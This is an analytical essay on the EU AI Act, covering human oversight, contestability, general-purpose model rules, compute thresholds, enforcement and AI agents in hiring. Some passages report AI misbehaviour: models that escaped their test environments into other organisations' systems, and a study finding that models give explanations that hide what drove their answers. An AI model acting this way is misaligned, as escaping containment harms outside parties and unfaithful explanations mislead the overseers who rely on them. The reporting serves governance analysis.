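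The experiment has limits. It paid participants for good predictions, and the generic models were somewhat more accurate on the researchers' data, so participants could earn more by following discriminatory advice. Real recruiters have a similar incentive, but they are also subject to equality law, and colleagues may question their decisions. In the Commission's summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) nevertheless concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

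Kyra Wilson and colleagues found much stronger deference in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, sometimes with simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little besides the recommendations to guide them, which may partly explain the difference from the European result.

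Practice may not solve the problem either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even when told how the algorithm worked.

Automation bias is also hard to prove in a particular case. To show that a recruiter relied too much on a ranking, an applicant would have to establish what the recruiter should have decided, and the provider and the employer may disagree about what a fair selection looks like. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now, but few rejected applicants can afford an expert witness.

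All these experiments concern oversight, where a reviewer sees the software's output and nobody has complained. In an appeal, the person the decision is about can supply a new fact or point to a mistake. Polish counsellors hardly ever changed a profile when they reviewed everyone, whereas platforms reverse 39% of the decisions that users contest. These rates are not really comparable, since people contest the decisions that look wrong, but they fit the idea that reviewers do better when somebody gives them a reason to look again.

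### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. A government can then adopt a faulty algorithm, cite the official supervising it as a safeguard, and blame that official when it fails. The requirement gives the public a false sense of security and distracts from whether the government should use the algorithm at all.

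A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his scores from COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not check how the software had calculated the scores, because the method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal, partly because the scores had not determined the sentence and judges remained free to disagree with them. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that this freedom is worth little, because even a conscientious judge can't tell how much weight a score deserves without knowing the reasons for it.

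One reply is that human oversight does more than correct errors. *Better together* identifies two other arguments for it in the literature: it makes a natural person accountable, and it allows for empathy and attention to individual circumstances. For example, a recruiter might understand that a gap in a CV was a year spent caring for a parent. The article accepts that the AI Act's rules only partly provide for these benefits.

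Oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. If results vary this much, it makes sense to test each arrangement, as Walter (2023) recommended to EU lawmakers in a policy brief. Where tests show that oversight fails to prevent harm or makes it worse, nobody should rely on it.

This reply amounts to agreeing with most of Green's point. He also wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and he would add a public decision on whether to use the algorithm. The main difference is that Green would keep the system out of use until the evidence exists, while the AI Act lets the provider sell it before then and requires the employer to appoint competent overseers.

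His criticism is more damaging to models that, unlike the AI Act, lower a system's risk class because a human is in control. The argument also applies to appeals. The Dutch government could cite a complete system of objections and courts, and that system made it easier to believe that parents who lost their cases had done something wrong.

### What makes a challenge usable?

People need to know about a decision before they can contest it. The EU's data protection supervisor warns in its guidance that people may be unaware of automated decisions about them (EDPS, 2025). Once they know, much depends on whether they have help.

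Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about software that a city could use to find illegal holiday rentals. When contesting a decision, interviewees wanted to work out the reasons for it with someone from the authority, have support from other people, and see responsibility shared among those who had built and used the system. An explanation sent by letter provides only a small part of this.

She also tested explanations, human oversight and appeals in a larger online study. Explanations made people think the organisation had informed them better, and appeals improved their view of the procedure. She found no similar evidence for human oversight, though a later study found that human involvement made decisions seem fairer. Perceived fairness matters because people who expect a fair hearing are more likely to ask for one. But it doesn't prove that the hearing corrects mistakes, and an organisation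 could raise it with a polite procedure that never changes a decision.

A usable way to challenge the applicant-ranking tool might start with a rejection email that mentions the ranking and lists the facts the software extracted from the CV. The applicant could correct a wrong entry with one click and add a short comment, without needing to understand the model. A recruiter who hasn't seen the applicant's score would then read the application, and the employer would wait a week before inviting anyone to interview. The wait would be the main burden on the employer, but it is probably also the most useful step for the applicant.

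### How much harm does contesting remove?

A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from a published study.

Expected uncorrected harm = *p* × *H* × (1 − *q* × *s* × *r*)

Here *p* is the chance of a wrong decision and *H* is the harm it does. Of the people wronged, a share *q* contest the decision, and a share *s* of those succeed. A successful challenge undoes a share *r* of the harm. Suppose 5% contest, 60% of them succeed, and success undoes 80% of the harm. Then *q* × *s* × *r* = 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.024, so contesting removes 2.4% of the harm.

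If the tool wrongly rejects 30 good applicants, one or two of them complain, and on average about one gets an interview. The table shows the results of changing the starting values one or two at a time.

| Change | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Every justified complaint succeeds (*s* = 1) | 4% |
| Success undoes all the harm (*r* = 1) | 3% |
| Both of these | 5% |
| Twice as many people contest (*q* = 0.1) | 4.8% |
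| Half of those wronged contest (*q* = 0.5) | 24% |
| Everyone wronged contests (*q* = 1) | 48% |

Doubling any of the three shares would double the harm removed, but the share of people who contest matters most here because it is so low. The proportion of harm removed can never exceed the smallest share, so if 5% of people contest, 95% of the harm would remain even with perfect reviewers and perfect remedies. In the Dutch case, the main limit was *s*, which was close to zero for many parents while the courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so more appeals would have achieved little.

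Preventing errors is often easier than correcting them on appeal. In the example, reducing the tool's error rate from 10% to 9% removes a tenth of the harm, about four times as much as the appeals procedure removes.

The formula also suggests how far a risk model should lower a system's harm level to account for redress. If each level is twice as bad as the one below, moving a system down one level implies that redress removes half the harm. With *s* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.8, redress would remove 48% of the harm even if every wronged person complained. The Polish insurance check might justify moving down a level, because patients can dispute an error on the spot. If all three shares were 0.95, contesting would remove about 86% of the harm.

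Averages don't show who bears the harm that goes uncorrected. If people with money, time and good language skills contest most often, that harm will fall mainly on people who were already worse off. Multiplying average shares also assumes that the three shares are independent of each other and of how badly each person was hurt. In Michigan they weren't independent, because more appeals meant a longer wait for everyone. Contesting also has drawbacks, including the stress of a dispute and the time reviewers spend on unjustified complaints.

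Other omissions make contesting look less useful than it is. An employer that expects complaints may test its tool more carefully before using it, which lowers *p* for everyone, including people who would never complain. One complaint can also reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. If an applicant discovers that the software misread her experience, the provider can repair the CV reader for every employer that uses it, but only if somebody passes the complaint on. If the recruiter just adds her to the interview list, the software will make the same mistake with the next vacancy.

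## Do the tiers fit general-purpose AI?

A provider finds its system's tier under the AI Act by comparing the system's intended purpose with the sensitive uses in Annex III. That works for a tool that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems, has no single purpose to compare. The model behind a chatbot might write a wedding speech and then rank job applications, and its provider doesn't know in advance which tasks users will request.

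The German matrices have the same problem because they also classify uses. The AI Ethics Impact Group could rate one recommendation algorithm five ways because it had picked five uses, but nobody could list every use of a large language model.

EU lawmakers kept the four tiers for AI systems and wrote separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a chat window. The European Parliament's research service says the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

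### The negotiations of 2022 and 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council added some in its negotiating position of 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If people might use a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would have adapted later. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

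Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that general-purpose models don't fit tiers based on use. They wrote that, unlike the AI the Commission had in mind in 2021, these models aren't built for a particular context and are so easy to use that one model can quickly reach an enormous number of people. A provider deciding whether its model was high-risk would have to guess how millions of people might use it. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested treating general-purpose AI as its own category, with a duty to keep looking for systemic risks, much as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms.

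The Parliament went some way towards this in June 2023, when it adopted a position that included duties for "foundation models", its term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Every provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, whether or not anyone used the model for a purpose on the high-risk list.

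Others thought that lawmakers should mostly regulate uses rather than the models themselves. In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer objected that a provider can't realistically analyse the risks of every conceivable application. They wanted strict rules for specific high-risk applications and narrower duties for developers, including on discrimination.

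In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risks come from how people use AI and not from the technology itself. They proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany also had commercial reasons for this position. They hoped that two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American companies, and both start-ups opposed strict rules for models.

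The argument for regulating uses works quite well for hiring. The employer knows what the job involves and what instructions the recruiter gave the chatbot, while the model's developer knows neither. The argument is much weaker when somebody uses a model to help build a biological weapon, because there is no law-abiding deployer to regulate. It also doesn't account for faults that many systems inherit from the same model. If a model underrates CVs with foreign names, its developer can probably correct this more cheaply than 10,000 employers can.

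Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. The Parliament got duties for every general-purpose model, but they are light except for models with systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. This code resembles the ones the three governments wanted, except that the duties are legally binding and the Commission can impose fines.

### What the providers of models must do

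The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

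According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, even if the models are open-source. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. It can affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread through the many systems that contain the model. For example, one wrongly rejected job applicant isn't a systemic risk, though the bias behind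 the rejection might become one if it were present in thousands of hiring tools.

### Counting training operations

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For most language models, a provider can estimate the number as follows:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

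Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more per parameter.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3.6 times the threshold. These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The provider can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware. Running 16,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for about 65 days gives the same total.

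| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²² | Just below the rough test for general-purpose models |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk |
| 400 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, just below the presumption |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, presumed to have systemic risk |

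A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than one would expect from the number. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. A person harmed by the model has no matching right to contest its classification and have it moved to the stricter class.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*, include the model's size, its training data and computing power, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The Commission also considers test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

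None of these criteria covers whether people can opt out of a decision or have it corrected, although the Commission must consider both before adding a use to Annex III. The criterion of reach comes closest, because job applicants can hardly avoid a model that most employers use.

### Is computing power a good measure of risk?

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above the threshold, from 12 developers. The number must be higher now. Epoch's count is partly based on estimates, because many developers don't disclose how they trained their models. An official count should in principle be possible, since the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

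*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that rose with the largest training run would catch about 15 new models a year. Systemic risk is supposed to be specific to the most advanced models, but a model that was among the best in 2023 may be ordinary in 2026 and still exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

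Capable models can also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and reported results on reasoning tests comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. R1's base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission would have to rely on its other criteria to classify such a model as having systemic risk.

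The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let smaller models outperform larger ones. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question, which doesn't add to the computing power used to train it.

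In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using training computation only to decide which models need a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it more easily than a model's capabilities. The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities and says it may use other measures in future.

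The Act's threshold is fairly close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. But these corrections take effort. Companies above the threshold have a strong incentive to show that their models are harmless, while the Commission has to find dangerous models below it for itself, because their providers have no reason to volunteer that information.

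### Risk tiers that companies write themselves

The Act doesn't divide models with systemic risk any further. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, leaves that to providers. For each systemic risk they identify, providers normally define "systemic risk tiers" based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Providers then explain which tiers they consider acceptable and how large a safety margin they need.

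For cyberattacks, a provider might put a model in the first tier if it can help a beginner exploit a known security flaw, and in the second if it can find new flaws in well-protected systems on its own. The provider might release a first-tier model with ordinary safeguards but delay a second-tier model until stronger ones were in place.

Letting companies define their own risk tiers makes sense because they know their models best and the dangers change faster than legislation. But two companies can define their tiers differently, so a second-tier model at one may be more dangerous than a third-tier model at the other. Each also has a commercial interest in finding its own model acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend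 on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, including the figures for computing power.

Following the code is voluntary. Many leading developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Parliament's research service points out that signing doesn't create the presumption of compliance that official standards do. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

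These tiers measure severity alone. The code requires signatories to analyse four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Severity seems the right measure for most of these. A right of appeal would not help the victims of an engineered virus, so it would be no reason to put a model in a lower tier.

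It makes less sense for discrimination. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but a model's tier doesn't depend on whether a rejected applicant can have her case reviewed. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes who must manage systemic risk at a provider. The code requires providers to assign responsibility for oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, but not for answering the people the model affects.

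### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force, unlike the high-risk rules. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

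Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They covered security, access for outside evaluators and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

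The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. It asked for every such case, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption. As of early December, there is no sign that the Commission has fined a provider or withdrawn a model.

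It may struggle to check the answers it gets. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the model evaluation unit, which has to deal with companies many times its size.

The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool for the public, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model. A job applicant could use the complaints tool to report a biased model, but the office supervises the model's provider and can't tell an employer to reconsider her application.

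### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

A chatbot is a way of using a model, but it is also an AI system, so it can still be high-risk under Annex III. This depends on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that advertises a chatbot for everything might say that it never intended any particular use.

The European Commission rejects this argument in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of May 2026. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the same uses. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all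 the provider's materials.

This resembles the Council's 2022 clause, which also let providers exclude high-risk uses but required them to do so in good faith. Lawmakers dropped that clause in favour of separate rules for models, and the Commission's draft brings back something similar through the definition of intended purpose.

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper interprets paragraph 12 as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm expects this to be a problem for many providers, because they advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and decisions by public authorities. They may have to stop advertising some of these uses.

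A provider that doesn't exclude these uses would have to manage the risks of hiring, marking exams and assessing asylum claims in a single product, which Hacker, Engel and Mauer thought unrealistic. Most providers will probably prefer to exclude these uses. That would at least stop companies from advertising a chatbot for hiring while denying responsibility for the results, but it wouldn't stop employers from using it that way.

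### A chatbot that ranks applicants

Suppose the employer with 300 applications uses a general chatbot instead of buying a specialised tool. Its recruiter uploads the CVs, describes the job and asks for a ranking. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, someone must take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. Who that is depends largely on what the chatbot company has told its customers.

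If the company advertises the chatbot for "every team, including HR", the chatbot is already high-risk under paragraph 12. The company is the provider and the employer is only the deployer.

If the company has consistently excluded recruitment as a use, the chatbot isn't high-risk until the employer uses it to recruit. Article 25 then makes the employer the provider, as it would if the employer used a general document-ranking program on CVs. The employer would take on all the provider's duties without having seen how the company trained the model.

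The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out the version that has applied since July 2026, in which the help that the original provider normally owes includes access for testing. But the statement that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk tier can also free its provider from any duty to help. An employer in this position can hardly comply, so in practice the rule bans ranking applicants with that chatbot.

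A software company could also build a hiring product on the same model and sell it under its own name. The company would then be the product's provider, and the model's developer would have to give it information about the model. Article 25 also requires the two to agree in writing on the technical help the company will get.

| How the employer gets the ranking | Provider of the high-risk system | What the original company owes that provider |
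|---|---|---|
| It uses a chatbot advertised for hiring | The chatbot company | Nothing further, since they are the same company |
| It uses a chatbot whose maker clearly excludes hiring | The employer | Possibly no help under Article 25 |
| It buys a hiring product built on the model | The software company | Information about the model and help under a written agreement |
| It puts its own name on a high-risk hiring product | The employer, though a contract can divide the duties differently | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing |

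Adapting the model doesn't normally make the employer responsible for the model itself. The European Commission sets the threshold at a third of the computing power used in the original training, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the 400-billion-parameter model. Further training on 100 million tokens of old job applications would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, 50,000 times less. The employer could still become the provider of the hiring system, and the additional training might well have taught the model to repeat the employer's past discrimination.

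It is legally unsettled who defines the intended purpose of a general-purpose system. DLA Piper writes that the user does, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what the provider intends. It is also unclear whether a recruiter who asks a chatbot for one ranking, perhaps without telling her manager, has changed the chatbot's purpose on the employer's behalf. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may clarify this.

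The second question may rarely reach an authority. A company that sells a hiring tool has to register it, and its customers know they bought it. But a recruiter's conversation with a chatbot leaves a record only in her account, which nobody else has reason to look at. The applicants would learn of it only if the employer told them.

An applicant who does find out could still get a misleading explanation from the employer. If the recruiter asks the chatbot why it ranked her 200th, it will give a fluent answer that may leave out what determined her rank. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

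A better test would be to change one detail in the CV, such as the applicant's name or age, and ask for the ranking again. That would produce the kind of counterfactual explanation the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Because a chatbot can give different answers to the same request, the employer would have to run each version several times. The applicant can't run the test herself unless she gets the recruiter's exact instructions and the other 299 CVs, which the employer has good reason to withhold.

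## Do the tiers fit AI agents?

A chatbot that ranks job applicants gives the ranking to a recruiter, who decides what to do with it. An AI agent also carries out the next steps. It pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser, email or a calendar, with limited direction from people. The AI Act's tiers and the German matrices work best for software whose output leads to an identifiable decision, and it can be hard to say which of an agent's actions was the decision.

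### One vacancy, thousands of steps

Suppose the employer replaces its ranking tool with a recruiting agent. The recruiter describes the job and asks the agent to arrange interviews. The agent searches 20,000 online profiles, writes to 1,000 people and receives 300 applications. It then ranks the applicants, books interviews with six of them and sends rejections to the other 294.

When an AI agent processes a job application, a mistake at any step can keep the applicant from getting the job. If the agent takes 50 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Most steps, such as summarising a CV or choosing a search term, look harmless in a log. An applicant who contests her rejection may get a recruiter to reconsider it, but a recruiter who relies on the agent's summary without opening the CV will probably repeat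 the mistake.

The provider may not know which tools the agent will use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an agent running a whole recruitment process could have broad discretion over how to filter candidates and which tools to check them with. It might send one applicant's details to a background-check service and accept another's CV without checking it. Neither applicant would know the employer had treated them differently.

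The 294 rejected applicants receive an email, but the 19,000 people whom the agent found and never contacted have no rejection to contest. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects someone's data from another source normally has to tell that person within a month, though the employer would probably invoke the exception for disproportionate effort. The risk tier protects these people better. The European Commission classifies software that searches for candidates as high-risk, so its provider has to check for bias even if the people the software overlooks never complain.

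Those who do want to complain may not know where to go, because the employer set the goal, one company built the agent, another trained the model inside it, and a third may have run the background check. An agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with its task. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that models Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing in 2026 entered outside organisations' systems. Those affected had no notice and no decision to appeal against.

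### Paragraphs 75, 76 and 90

The European Commission's draft guidelines address agents in three paragraphs. Under paragraph 75, linked components count as one AI system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 removes a component's exemption from the high-risk tier when it is part of such a system, even if it performs only a narrow procedural task.

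The table applies the draft's recruitment examples to the agent's steps. The draft has no example of a tool that only sends rejections, so that entry is an inference.

| Step | Tier if sold as a separate tool | Can the employer undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for people to contact | High-risk | Yes, while the post is open, but the people it missed won't ask |
| Acknowledging applications | Exempt | Yes, with a second email |
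| Checking professional licences against official registers | Exempt | Yes, if somebody notices |
| Ranking applicants | High-risk | Yes, until the interview places are full |
| Booking interviews | Exempt | Usually |
| Sending rejections | Probably exempt if a recruiter made each decision | Only partly, once the applicant has read the email |

Inside the recruiting agent, all these steps belong to one high-risk system. The licence check shows why that makes sense. As a separate tool, it reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff look into any problem. In the agent, "not confirmed" might go straight into the ranking, so an applicant whose name is misspelt in the register could fall to the bottom without anyone finding out why.

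Paragraph 76 exempts functions from the rule if they are separable and don't feed into the decision. An ordinary calendar program doesn't become high-risk because a recruiting agent uses it to book interviews. But if the agent records how quickly applicants answer its scheduling emails and ranks those who reply slowly lower, the scheduling component is part of the high-risk system.

The three paragraphs aren't quite consistent. Paragraph 90 also removes the exemption from any component of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the system must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it would cover separable functions that paragraph 76 leaves out. It cites paragraph 72 for an explanation, but that paragraph is about the difference between people and companies. The matching text is in paragraph 75, which does require a high-risk purpose, so the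 Commission probably meant the narrower rule. It could correct the wording in the final guidelines, which EU AI Regulation Decoded expects by the end of the year (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, 2026).

The recruiting agent is high-risk on either reading. The system's boundary is less clear when the agent selects tools as it goes. The European Commission wants providers to assess a system's purpose before they sell it, and paragraph 75 refers to how its components "are configured". If the agent finds a background-check service online six months later, the provider will not have assessed any configuration that includes it. The provider could restrict the agent to an approved list of tools, which would make the agent less flexible but let an auditor know what to examine.

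### An assistant clears Thursday afternoon

The manager who is due to interview the six applicants also uses a personal assistant, an agent that handles his email, calendar and travel. He asks it to clear Thursday afternoon so that he can catch a train. It cancels two of the job interviews and sends apologies. It offers no new times because his calendar is full until the employer has to choose. The manager assumes that the two applicants withdrew, and he hires one of the other four.

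Nobody meant to reject the two applicants, but for them the result is the same as a rejection.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories and sets out the legal duties each one triggers. Recruiting agents are high-risk, while personal assistants have only transparency duties under the AI Act. This classification of personal assistants assumes that the provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses, as paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines requires of broadly marketed systems. Even without that exclusion, scheduling would be unlikely to put the assistant in a higher tier, because the European Commission exempts interview scheduling as "purely logistical". In this case, though, a scheduling change removed two candidates from the selection.

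The Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, could help. Nannini and colleagues interpret these duties as extending to people who receive an agent's emails and may not realise that an agent wrote them. If the apology said that an AI assistant had sent it, an applicant might phone to ask whether the manager really meant to cancel, and he would probably welcome the call.

A formal challenge would be harder. She could argue that the GDPR lets her contest the cancellation because it was a solely automated decision that significantly affected her. The employer could reply that the software changed an appointment and made no decision about her. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, wouldn't help because they compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but not for a missed interview.

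### Does the AI Act cover agents?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act covers agents because its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to include them, although agents are not a separate category. The Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies if the risks require them. It considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, whatever their tier.

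Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act covers agents, but they conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet its requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

The recruiting agent could drift in an ordinary way, by remembering whom the recruiter invites and beginning to favour similar people. The Act allows a system to keep learning within limits that the provider planned and assessed in advance. An unplanned change that affects compliance can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. But if the agent drifts gradually, people may not realise that it needs one.

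*Ahead of the Curve*, by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, was one of the first full analyses of how the EU AI Act applies to AI agents. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published it in June 2025. In a talk about the research, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet (2025) explained that the Act regulates both the model and the agent built on it, through different chapters. The report matched particular safeguards to the Act's articles. But as Nannini and colleagues note, Oueslati and Staes-Polet expected that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

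Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers assumed that a system has clear boundaries when deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's responsibilities are easy to separate. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. Providers of high-risk systems must state their systems' accuracy, for instance, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have no single correct answer to measure against. A public body may also assess an agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but the agent may later behave differently.

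They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A low tier seems right, because selling snacks is not on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses and the losses were small, but knowing the system's purpose would not have helped anyone predict what it did.

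Neither group thinks that agents escape the Act, and Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft guidelines because they clarify when broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The two groups differ over how much a provider can settle in advance. Nannini and colleagues want the provider to list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rules built around individual models or systems can deal with risks that arise in use. The personal assistant example supports the second view, because the provider could hardly have listed the two applicants in advance.

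Some harm comes from the interaction of two agents. For example, an applicant's assistant might answer an interview offer by saying that she is busy that day, and the recruiting agent might treat this as a withdrawal. She would lose the interview even though each message was reasonable. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati ask how model providers should deal with this kind of risk when no single output is harmful. They find no guidance on it in the code of practice for general-purpose models.

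Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, focuses on interactions like this one, between agents from different organisations. When one provider controls all the agents, it can at least test them together. Here the employer's agent is high-risk, but the applicant's assistant probably isn't, because the European Commission excludes job-search tools that candidates control from the high-risk category. It isn't clear that either provider has to test the two agents together.

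### Approval, interruption, undo and challenge

A review may come too late if an agent has already sent an email or moved money. Nannini and colleagues argue that where irreversible actions leave an unacceptable risk, a high-risk agent needs real-time controls, such as confirmation prompts and, where possible, an undo function. These controls are not open to the same people as a later challenge.

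| Safeguard | When | Who can use it | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before an action | The agent's user | The user, and other people if the user considers their interests |
| Interruption | During the task | The user or the organisation running the agent | People whom the agent has not yet affected |
| Undo | After an action | Usually the user | The user, and other people if somebody notices the mistake in time |
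| Challenge | After a decision | The person affected | That person, if she knows about it and somebody can still change the result |

Whether a user approves an action depends on how the assistant describes it. If the assistant had asked the manager, "Cancel two meetings on Thursday?", he would have agreed, because he wanted to catch his train. If it had asked whether to cancel two job interviews, he would probably have said no. Both prompts give him control over his diary, but only the second gives the applicants any protection.

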